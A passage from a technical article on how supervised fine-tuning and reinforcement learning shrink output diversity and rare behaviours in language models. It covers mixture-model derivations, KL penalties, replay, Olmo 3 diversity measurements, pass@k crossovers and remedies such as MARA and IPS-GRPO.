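If a model is a mixture with weight w on an old component and 1 − w on a new one, and only the new component produces the training examples, the old component adds −ln(1 − w) to the loss on each example. This is 2.30 at w = 0.9, 0.105 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0. The loss rises with w because any probability given to old behaviour is taken from the new examples. The quality of the old behaviour doesn't affect the loss, because that behaviour never appears in the data.

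The same thing happens when the components overlap. Write w as σ(z), so that training adjusts an unrestricted number z, and let

ρ(y) = w·p_old(y) / q(y)

be the probability that output y came from the old component. Differentiating log q(y) with respect to z gives ρ(y) − w. Gradient descent on the SFT loss therefore changes z at the rate

(average of ρ over new examples) − w

The average of ρ over the model's own outputs would be exactly w. Its average over the new examples is smaller, because they look less like the old behaviour than the model's outputs do. As a result, z keeps falling as long as w is above zero.

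The decline slows over time. With no overlap, z falls at rate w, so a small share shrinks at a rate of about w². Going from 1% to 0.5% takes roughly ten times as long as going from 10% to 5%. An SFT run can therefore stop far from its optimum even when that optimum is complete loss of the old mode, especially with a low learning rate. The 0.12 in Chen and colleagues' simulation was measured partway through such a decline, when the new mode had reached its goal. With more training on new data alone, the loss of the old mode would have kept growing.

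#### Why drift falls with separation

For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse reverse KL toward a target that contains both an old and a new component. Suppose both components are bell curves with the same spread, with distances measured in standard deviations. The model's old component already has the right mean, μ_old. Its new component has mean m and should have mean μ_new.

Moving the old component can help only where the model and the target differ in shape. For outputs that clearly belong to the old component, the model and the target differ only by a constant factor, so these outputs do not cause it to move. Any movement comes from outputs that could belong to either component.

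To put a number on this, take the slope of a mixture's log-probability at y. It points from y toward a weighted average of the two means, and the weights are the probabilities that y came from each component. Subtracting the target's slope from the model's, and averaging over old outputs, gives the gradient on the old mean:

w · [ ε_model·(m − μ_old) − ε_target·(μ_new − μ_old) ]

Here ε_model is the average probability that the model's mixture would attribute an old output to the new component, and ε_target is the same for the target's mixture. For a mixture with old share w,

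ε = average over old outputs of (1 − w)·p_new / ( w·p_old + (1 − w)·p_new )

A sum a + b is never less than 2√(ab). Applying this to the denominator gives

ε ≤ ½ · √((1 − w)/w) · ∫ √(p_old·p_new)

If the two means are δ apart, completing the square shows that √(p_old·p_new) is a bell curve halfway between them, multiplied by exp(−δ²/8), so its integral is exp(−δ²/8). This is 0.61 at δ = 2, 0.14 at δ = 4, 0.011 at δ = 6 and 0.0003 at δ = 8. With equal shares and δ = 6, the mixture attributes at most about 0.6% of old outputs to the new component.

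This protects old skills that look nothing like the new task better than it protects skills closely related to that task. ε_model depends on the separation between the old component and the model's *current* new component, which may start much closer to the old one than where it ends up.

SFT has much the same protection against drift. If the components don't overlap, neither direction of KL makes a correct old component drift. In this model, SFT on new data differs from RL in share loss. Both results also require each component to have its own parameters. A real network reuses weights across components, so a component can drift even when its outputs are easy to tell apart from the others'. In Costa and Vicente's harmless control, for example, fine-tuning on secure code made the model's role-played personas less consistent.

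### What replay changes

Replay means mixing old samples into training. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that it does different jobs in SFT and RL.

In SFT, replay changes the optimum. If 5% of the examples come from the old component, the training data are themselves a mixture with an old share of 5%, and the best model has w = 0.05. This holds whatever share the base model had, so 5% replay would pull a behaviour down from 30% as well as up from zero. (The calculation has no prompts in it. If the old examples come with their own prompts, the model can learn to answer those prompts in the old way nearly every time, even though they make up only 5% of the data.)

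In RL toward a target that already includes the old behaviour, the optimum is right without replay, but small batches can miss rare behaviour. With an old share of 1%, 53% of batches of 64 contain no old sample, so their updates are effectively based on new behaviour alone. Replacing 5% of the sampling with old outputs cuts this fraction to

(0.95 × 0.99)^64 ≈ 2%

The average number of old samples in a batch rises from 0.64 to 3.8. To keep the objective unchanged, training has to weight each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the replay mixture. If old and new samples don't overlap, old ones get a weight of 0.17 and new ones 1.05. No weight can exceed 1/0.95, so the correction avoids the high variance that such reweighting often causes. The gradient is the same on average, but old behaviour contributes a little to almost every update instead of a lot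 to a few. Leaving out the weights also raises the share of old behaviour in the target, which may be desirable.

The old samples can come from the current model instead of an archive. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which the latest checkpoint answers some old prompts and the high-scoring answers are added to the SFT data. Replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay in every comparison. The paper attributes the method's success to the on-policy distribution, but this result suggests that the quality filter matters too.

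### How RL can forget less and still collapse

Studies that find RL preserves old skills mostly test different prompts from studies that find it destroys variety. Suppose the model that splits 90/10 between factorising and completing the square also passes 80% of coding tests. After RL on quadratics, it always factorises and still passes 80% of coding tests. Chen and colleagues' measure would show no forgetting, because accuracy on the untrained coding task is unchanged, while a count of the methods used on quadratics would show complete collapse.

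Behaviours compete directly in answers to the same training prompt, because their shares add up to 1. Factorising and completing the square don't compete with anything on a coding prompt. The RL objective doesn't act directly on answers to prompts outside training, so a model with separate parameters for each prompt would answer them exactly as before. Any loss of behaviours on those prompts is a side effect of shared weights. The SFT theorem treats the model as one distribution in which a behaviour has one share, so it applies directly to the training prompts. It applies to other prompts only to the extent that a behaviour's shares on different prompts change together, as they did in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with twenty characters.

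The retention theorem for RL is also consistent with collapse on training prompts. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the optimum keeps the old behaviour at its share in the target, but they assume a target that already gives it the desired share. SFT toward the same mixture would keep it too, as the replay result shows, so the guarantee comes from the target rather than the direction of the KL.

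An ordinary reward seldom produces such a target. The optimum is the tilted distribution, so the old behaviour's share depends on its reward and on β. Suppose a model answers in prose 90% of the time and in JSON, a structured data format, 10% of the time, and the check passes only JSON. At β = 0.05, prose makes up about 2 in 100 million outputs in the target. Training with reverse KL would nearly eliminate prose by matching this target accurately. For prose to keep half the outputs, β would have to be 0.455. An ideal model would still write prose on every prompt outside the training set.

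Even with a positive KL penalty, the optimum can contain none of the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find this for TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on a single hard problem while trying to solve it, using an objective that gives extra weight to the highest rewards. In their mixture model, training can adjust only the shares of two fixed, overlapping components. The optimal share of the old component is zero unless the penalty exceeds a threshold. The tilted distribution avoids this because it can adjust each output separately. How much of a behaviour survives may therefore depend on which adjustments a network can make, as well as on β.

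#### Forgetting within the training task

A model can also lose skills on the very kind of problem that RL is training it to solve. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) compared each test problem's current success rate with its best rate at any checkpoint so far. During ordinary RL on mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points as measured by the best rates, but had lost 17.5 of them by the end, for a net gain of 10.7. Taking the best of several noisy measurements can exaggerate both the gain and the loss. Still, success rates on individual problems clearly rose and fell much more than the average accuracy showed, and the model had substantial losses on the training problems too.

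Shen and colleagues' explanation is that the effective training data keep changing even though the set of prompts is fixed. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures, so the problems that drive the updates change as the model improves. The answers the model samples also change. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The answers were identical in both cases, so any difference came from their order. Shuffling gave a higher pass@64 in five of six settings. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, pass@64 was 77.6% with shuffled data and 71.2% in the original order.

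Shuffling isn't possible during RL because the later answers don't exist yet, so the researchers tried replaying earlier successes. They added an SFT loss on stored correct answers, with a weight of 0.1, and favoured problems on which the model had recently done poorly. Compared with ordinary RL, this raised pass@64 in all eight settings tested. It raised pass@1 in seven and lowered it by 0.9 points in the other. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, the drop from the best success rates shrank from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final pass@1 rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Unlike the weighted replay in Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis, this method deliberately changes the objective by rewarding the model for keeping its past solutions likely.

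A KL penalty was a weaker substitute for replay. At high learning rates, ordinary RL on mathematics collapsed. Replay kept training stable, but the penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse. On coding, where the base model could already solve most of the solvable problems within 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability. But it pulls the model toward the base model, so it can't preserve solutions first learned during the run.

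## Measuring diversity loss from one training stage to the next

Counting the share of outputs that show each behaviour works when a developer already knows which behaviours to look for. Most behaviours of a general chat model have no marker, and nobody has listed them all. Researchers therefore usually measure the overall diversity of the outputs before and after each training stage.

The usual procedure is to sample several outputs from every saved checkpoint for each of a few hundred prompts, score how varied each prompt's outputs are, and average the scores over the prompts. The temperature, the cutoff for unlikely tokens, the length limit and the number of outputs all affect the scores, so they must be the same for every checkpoint. Comparing outputs across prompts, rather than within each one, measures whether the model answers every question in the same style.

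In an early study of this kind, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew 16 outputs per prompt and found that RLHF reduced variety compared with SFT, both within prompts and across them. This comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### What the metrics measure

The simplest metrics count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so a corrected version, EAD, divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. Both metrics count a paraphrase as a new output, so a model that always solves a problem by factorising gets a high score if it uses different words each time.

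Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, report how well several metrics do on a benchmark in which people wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of one continuation. With the best possible threshold, distinct-n told the two kinds of set apart about 74% of the time, and a metric based on sentence embeddings did so 83% to 90% of the time. On a harder subset, distinct-n fell to 51%, which is chance, while embeddings still managed 76% to 85%. (The correlation between distinct-n and the labels is almost exactly zero there, which suggests that the benchmark's makers chose the subset to defeat word counts.)

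An embedding metric turns each output into a vector, using the same kind of text encoder as clustering, and takes 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. It is 0 when all the vectors point the same way. The result depends on what the encoder represents. Two proofs of the same theorem by different methods share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so a general-purpose encoder may place them close together.

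The Vendi score uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of distinct outputs. For K outputs, put the cosine similarities in a K × K matrix, divide it by K and find its eigenvalues λᵢ. The score is

exp( −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ )

The Vendi score of K outputs is 1 if they are all identical and K if their vectors are all at right angles. It doesn't count behaviours, although people often read it as the number of modes. For example, 16 answers that form no groups, with every pair a distance of 0.12 apart, have a Vendi score of 1.9.

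Neither embedding metric responds much to rare behaviours. Suppose a model has two behaviours, with identical vectors within each behaviour and vectors at right angles between them. In a large sample, the scores are:

| Minority share | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.38 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Losing a behaviour with a 1% share lowers the Vendi score by 0.06, which ordinary variation in wording would hide. Even if the model keeps the behaviour at that share, 85% of 16-output sets won't contain it. These metrics can show which training stage to examine more closely, but a developer who cares about a particular minority behaviour still has to count how often it occurs.

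On tasks with an automatic check, pass@k is more sensitive to rare successes. The usual estimate takes n samples, of which c are correct, and calculates the fraction of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 16 gives a pass@4 of 25%. Putting a success rate of 1/16 into the earlier formula gives 22.8%, which is too low on average. Besides ignoring how many methods a model has, pass@k rewards lucky guesses on questions with short answers.

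### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3 released its weights after every stage of training, so outsiders can measure the effect of each stage separately. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and contested questions. It sampled 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

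The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. In the Instruct line, SFT used about 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR without a KL penalty. The third line, RL-Zero, applied RL directly to the base model. The researchers removed Think's reasoning and scored only its final answers.

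The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 in both the Think and Instruct lines. It uses the same embeddings as the distances, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Counting n-grams would have given the opposite impression on some tasks. For Think's stories, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. (EAD also penalises repetition within an output, so part of the rise may come from the base model repeating itself.)

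Most of the diversity loss in these models therefore came before the RL stage. Adding a KL penalty to RL in response to the finished model's lack of variety would keep the model close to a distribution that had already lost most of its variety.

The main exception is GSM8K in the Instruct line. DPO had raised the embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and RL then cut it to 0.078, a drop equal to 37% of the base model's distance. The removal of mistakes explains little of this drop, because accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% and the distance among correct answers fell about as much, from 0.137 to 0.074. GSM8K answers can be checked and rewarded automatically, and one would expect RL to concentrate probability most on such tasks.

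#### What the comparison can't separate

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so Instruct's path from the base model was a loss of 62 points, a gain of 24, then losses of 23 and 5. The gain may come from the broader mix of sources, as the researchers suggest, but further training on any sufficiently different data might have had the same effect. The two SFT datasets also differ in content and in whether they include reasoning, so the study doesn't establish that having only two teachers caused Think's large drop. Testing that would require two runs from the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from many.

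The order of the stages matters too. DPO lowered diversity by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct, but Think had much less left before DPO began.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it appears, because most of the RL-Zero models changed little in other ways. Their single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

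The matched temperature is a smaller problem. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, and using 0.6 instead lowered the model's embedding distance by 11% on average, far less than the drop at SFT.

The researchers also made Think skip its written reasoning to check whether that step narrows its answers. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, but their own summarisation figures show that it did. On Reddit posts, the embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it rose similarly on the two news datasets. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the recovered variety may just be bad summaries. On most other tasks the distance barely changed, which supports the view that the narrowing is in the weights.

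### Lost variety or fewer mistakes?

Wrong answers usually differ from right ones and from each other, so a model that stops making mistakes will score as less diverse even if it keeps every correct method in its original proportion. The filtered model would show this pattern. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, the Olmo 3 researchers calculated embedding distance twice, once over all outputs and once over correct outputs only. If the distance falls by 0.10 over all outputs and by 0.06 over correct ones, about 60% of the drop comes from narrowing and the rest from removing errors.

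They report that genuine narrowing accounts for 83% of the drop on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The distances they list for the final models give higher figures for some tasks, about 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP. The tasks rank in the same order either way, but the claim that most of the loss on MBPP was harmless holds only if the 38% figure is right.

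The HumanEval result rests on little data. According to the study's pass@16 figures, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once, so its correct answers come from at most about 23 problems. On every task, the base model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy prompts, while the trained model's come from nearly all prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts on which both models gave at least two correct answers.

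A diversity score over all outputs can be misleading. In one RL-Zero model trained for longer on code, single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the embedding distance across all outputs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Among correct outputs alone, however, the distance was only 0.071. The overall score would suggest that the model had lost no variety, although its working programs were very similar to one another.

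Variety among correct answers doesn't always have practical value. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Even so, a single answer from Think was correct more often than the base model's most common answer out of 16.

This separation isn't possible for stories or contested questions, because they have no correct answer. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, both finished models kept 22% of the base model's embedding distance. On story writing, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The judge compared one pair of stories at a time, so its preferences can't show whether the loss of variety matters, though a reader who asks for ten stories would notice that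 they are alike.

### The same pattern in OLMo 2

Khoriaty and colleagues used a different metric on an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads ten answers to the same prompt one after another. If the answers resemble each other, the later ones become easier to predict. The metric is the bits per byte needed to encode the last answer using the reader model's predictions after it has read the others, averaged over random orderings. Because gibberish is always hard to predict, they multiply this by a coherence score, which is low when the reader model assigns the individual answers low probability.

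| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total drop on the first set and 63% on the second, while RLVR accounts for no more than about 5% on either. This agrees with the Olmo 3 result. However, most of these prompts are open-ended requests that no automatic check could score, so they would not reveal a loss confined to mathematics, such as the one on GSM8K.

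The base model received the bare prompt, but the later versions received it inside a chat template, so the first drop in diversity combines the effects of training and the change of format. The answers also stop after 100 tokens, which is enough to compare openings but not whole arguments or plots.

In tests on artificial sets of answers, the metric gave its highest score to a mixed set of middling coherence, although Khoriaty and colleagues had designed it to favour the coherent set with several modes. It might therefore score a base model too highly if the model occasionally produces nonsense. The metric was also less accurate than sentence embeddings on every task in the human-written benchmark. It is useful mainly as a check on other metrics, because it has different weaknesses.

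### Does a falling pass@k mean lost ability?

The best-known evidence that RL narrows a model comes from pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base or instruction-tuned models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

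They tested several simple explanations. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved only slightly. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. The optimum at that β is almost the same as the filtered model, so the penalty failed to help because of how training proceeded.

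Such a crossover on an RLVR run's training prompts means that the run fell short of the optimum, because the optimum never has a lower pass rate than the base model. On new prompts, it may also mean that training on one problem made the answers to another worse.

#### A few lost problems are enough

A crossover can occur even when training makes the model worse at only a few problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 50% on 97 of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48.5%, but the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 97%, and the base model overtakes it at k = 69.

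*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found something close to this in real models. The average success rate rose at nearly every level of difficulty, and the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of base-solved problems on which the trained model had converged on one wrong answer. In controlled runs on 3,000 new problems, a model trained with GRPO fell behind the base model from about k = 200, while one trained with SFT stayed ahead up to k = 4,096. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only rarely. In its simplified two-mode model, the correct answer is the minority behaviour, and the small-sample problem recurs because training can converge on a wrong answer before ever sampling the correct one.

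SFT's good result here is consistent with its large losses in Olmo 3 because the two metrics measure different things. On geometry problems, Think's SFT stage cut embedding distance by 46% and raised pass@16 from 50.3% to 59.5%. The model learned from the teachers' examples to solve more problems in fewer ways. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model distilled from a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

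#### What the dispute is about

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR-trained models remain "bounded by" the abilities of their base models. Part of their argument is that the base model predicts the trained model's solutions well, which they measured with perplexity on two competition problems. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so in a 1,000-token solution, a single step that the base model would take once in a million attempts raises it by only about 1.4%. The test could therefore miss a rare step that makes a solution new.

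Chen and colleagues disagree, noting that pass@256 can fall even when some problems become newly solvable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that whether a crossover occurs depends on the problems. It occurs if and only if the damage affects a large enough group of hard problems that the base model occasionally solves. This would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the trained model stayed ahead after prolonged RL.

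The evidence supports the claim that common RLVR recipes make some solvable problems practically unsolvable. It doesn't establish a general limit on what RL can teach, and the small transformer that learned new shortcuts is, for practical purposes, a counterexample to such a limit.

How strictly the grader treats answer format can also exaggerate or hide a crossover. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the right answer, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Under a stricter rule, some of RL's gain in pass@1 comes from the model learning where to put its answer.

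A small number of problems also makes differences in scores less reliable. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, Chen and colleagues' base model solved 16 (53.3%) at k = 256 and the GRPO model solved 14 (46.7%). Repeated sampling can also produce apparent losses when the model hasn't changed. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 goes unsolved in 37% of fresh sets of 256 attempts. To see how many losses come from chance alone, a developer can sample the base model twice and compare the number of problems lost between the two runs with the number lost after training.

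### Behaviours that appear only on request

Evaluators can look for a behaviour that has become rare by sampling more or by prompting the model for it. Since a prompt can greatly change a behaviour's share of outputs, a model that almost never expresses an opinion by default may still express it whenever a user asks. None of the scores above would distinguish this model from one that can no longer express the opinion at all.

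Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured both a model's default answers and whether it could still be steered to either side. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. At each checkpoint, they asked the model held-out questions with a neutral prompt, then with instructions to follow each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

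With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability was high at first and declined as training continued. In the RLHF and DPO runs, the decline after a given number of steps was larger when the regularisation was weaker. Both effects extended to topics left out of the training data.

In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, it identified the right answer but didn't select it. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability while mostly preserving the new default, so a developer can have a strong default without giving up the other view.

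Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one side only, so the size of the loss they measured doesn't apply to ordinary chat models, whose training mixes many aims. Their method can still be used on those models. It requires a list of the views to ask for, but far fewer samples than waiting for a rare view to appear unprompted. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words, so a multiple-choice test can give the false impression that a model has lost a view.

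## Choosing a method to keep minority behaviours

The right remedy for a shrinking behaviour depends on why it is shrinking. A developer can find out by comparing its measured share with its share in the tilted distribution, calculated from base-model samples. If the behaviour has almost no share in the tilted distribution either, the objective has to change, because better training would only bring the model closer to that distribution. If its share is 15% there but 1% after the run, the training process has to change. Measuring the model that enters RL also helps, because RL can do little for a behaviour that SFT has already made too rare to sample.

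### When β is too small for the reward gaps

If a wanted behaviour earns slightly less than its rival, a larger β lets more of it survive. But Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that developers can't raise β freely, because the penalty also holds the model near a base model that serves people less well. In the earlier example, the best behaviour earns 1.0 and has a base share of 10%, another earns 0.9 and also starts at 10%, and a poor one earns nothing but starts at 80%, so a larger β also keeps more of the poor behaviour.

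| Setting | Share of the 0.9 behaviour | Share of the poor behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 11.9% | almost 0 | 0.988 |
| β = 0.16 | 34.5% | 1.0% | 0.955 |
| β = 0.3 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 0.822 |
| β = 0.05, rewards capped at 0.9 | 50% | almost 0 | 0.950 |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.16 nearly triples the wanted minority's share and lowers reward by 0.033. Raising it further to 0.3 adds about one percentage point to that share and lowers reward by another 0.133, because the increase mostly protects the poor behaviour.

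Multiplying every reward by a constant is equivalent to changing β. Capping rewards has a different effect, because it removes the gap between good behaviours while keeping the gap between good and poor ones. A cap makes most sense when the reward differences above it are smaller than the reward model's error. The last row gives the average of the original, uncapped rewards.

Kruszewski and colleagues measured the downside of a large β in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. They trained it on about 10,000 theorems with a pass/fail reward and tested it on 200 others. GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0% and lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%. With β = 0.1, pass@256 was 87.0%, but pass@1 reached only 60.7%, so the penalty eliminated nearly two thirds of the gain in pass@1.

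The formula doesn't predict this trade-off. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with a 55% pass rate would reach more than 99.99% at the optimum, so the penalty probably preserved variety mainly by slowing the run. A developer considering a large β should therefore also look at an early checkpoint from a run without a penalty, which might offer the same compromise with less computation. In Li and colleagues' database experiments, models trained with a reverse KL penalty and β above 0.02 did no better at the task than those trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant without a penalty.

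Resetting the reference model can undo the protection. Some developers periodically replace it with the current model, and each round multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Ten fully optimised rounds at β = 0.5 have the same result as one at β = 0.05. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses training as a series of such steps. It proves a sufficient condition for keeping coverage, based on the KL divergence between the model each step produces and that step's exact target.

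### When the optimum itself is narrow

If two behaviours earn equal reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the base model, whatever the value of β. A larger β therefore does not help when one of them is much rarer than the other in the base model. Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, instead raises the reward of good but rare outputs.

The size of the increase follows from the earlier formula for the ratio of two outputs' probabilities in the tilted distribution. Setting that ratio to 1 and taking logarithms gives

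r₁ − r₂ = β · ln( p₀(y₂)/p₀(y₁) )

Suppose the base model writes one correct proof 3% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and both receive a reward of 1. At β = 0.05, adding a bonus of 0.05 × ln 30, or 0.17, to the rarer proof's reward, for a total of 1.17, makes the two proofs equally likely at the optimum. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0034 is enough.

In each batch, MARA considers the outputs whose reward is at least a chosen threshold, and takes the one with the highest base probability as the anchor. Every output above the threshold then gets the reward

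r(anchor) + β · ln( p₀(anchor)/p₀(y) )

The others keep their original rewards. Training with a KL penalty already computes the base probabilities, so the change takes about two lines of code. For rewards without a known range, the threshold can be an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

MARA worked well on the task of picking 1 or 2 at random, where ordinary training had nearly always collapsed. Many runs ended close to an even split and produced as many correctly formatted answers as before. The results were less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model.

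| Training | Training reward | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO, a policy-gradient method | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on the number of distinct kinds are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a gain that is unlikely to be noise. Embedding diversity fell about as much as it did with RLOO. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as a change that "improves diversity with no loss in quality". That description fits the 1-or-2 task better than the chat results.

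MARA also has a less obvious cost. For outputs above the threshold, the bonus cancels the base probability in the KL penalty and leaves only −β·ln p(y), which is an entropy bonus. The base model's preference for readable text then has no effect among those outputs, so the reward and threshold have to exclude garbled ones. (Preference matching without its threshold had the same weakness.)

If every acceptable output is equally likely, behaviours with more acceptable wordings get larger shares, so a method with 1,000 wordings would get ten times the share of a method with 100. A developer who can classify outputs could instead give every output of the minority behaviour the same reward bonus. In the 90/10 quadratic example, with equal rewards and β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.11 produces an even split and a bonus of 0.055 gives the minority 25%. The wordings within each method keep their base ratios,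 but the model may learn to imitate the features the classifier detects.

### When training favours frequent answers

Policy gradients reinforce common answers more often than rare ones, so a minority behaviour can disappear even when the optimal policy would include it. Sinha and colleagues correct for this with inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. They call the GRPO version IPS-GRPO.

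Suppose a group of 8 contains five answers with correct outcome A, one with correct outcome B and two wrong answers. In ordinary GRPO, the average reward is 0.75, so A and B both score 0.25 above it. With inverse probability scaling, each A gets a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6, B gets 1/(1/8) = 8 and the average is 2. Each A is 0.4 below average and B is 6 above it, so training moves probability from A to B.

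If the frequencies were exact, the logit of outcome i would change at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ · Σₖ rₖ

This is zero when each outcome's share is proportional to its reward, pᵢ = rᵢ/Σₖ rₖ. With pass/fail rewards, all correct outcomes get equal shares, whatever their shares in the base model. With graded rewards, the method can give mediocre outcomes too large a share. A hundred outcomes worth 0.1 each would together get ten times the share of a single outcome worth 1.

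Sinha and colleagues tested language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems for which researchers can list every valid answer. They measured recovery, the fraction of those answers that appeared in each model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

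These are large gains, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, recovery with groups of 4 was 17.6%, barely better than GRPO. With groups of 8, it was 27.5% or 42.0%, depending on the minimum frequency the method allows in its division. With groups of 32, the minimum that worked best for groups of 8 and 16 gave 25.6%. A developer would have to tune both the group size and the minimum frequency. Recovery also doesn't measure how many of a model's answers were invalid.

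Sinha and colleagues' results on designing drug molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 good molecules, while REINVENT, an established method, found one. When GX-Chen and colleagues used REINVENT on a task with the same name and reward threshold, it found 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. In Sinha and colleagues' test, it failed to find 100 in 5,000 evaluations. The two set-ups must have differed, and IPS-GRPO's large advantage may partly reflect a weak baseline.

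Inverse probability scaling needs outcomes that a program can count. All correct solutions to a typical mathematics problem have the same final answer, so a developer who wants to keep several methods would have to classify the solutions by method. The technique also doesn't apply directly to versions of PPO that use a second network to estimate rewards.

Uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, needs no categories. It leaves the total upward push on a group's correct answers unchanged but gives more of it to the less likely ones. If the group has n correct answers, answer i gets the fraction

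(1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/pᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/pⱼ)

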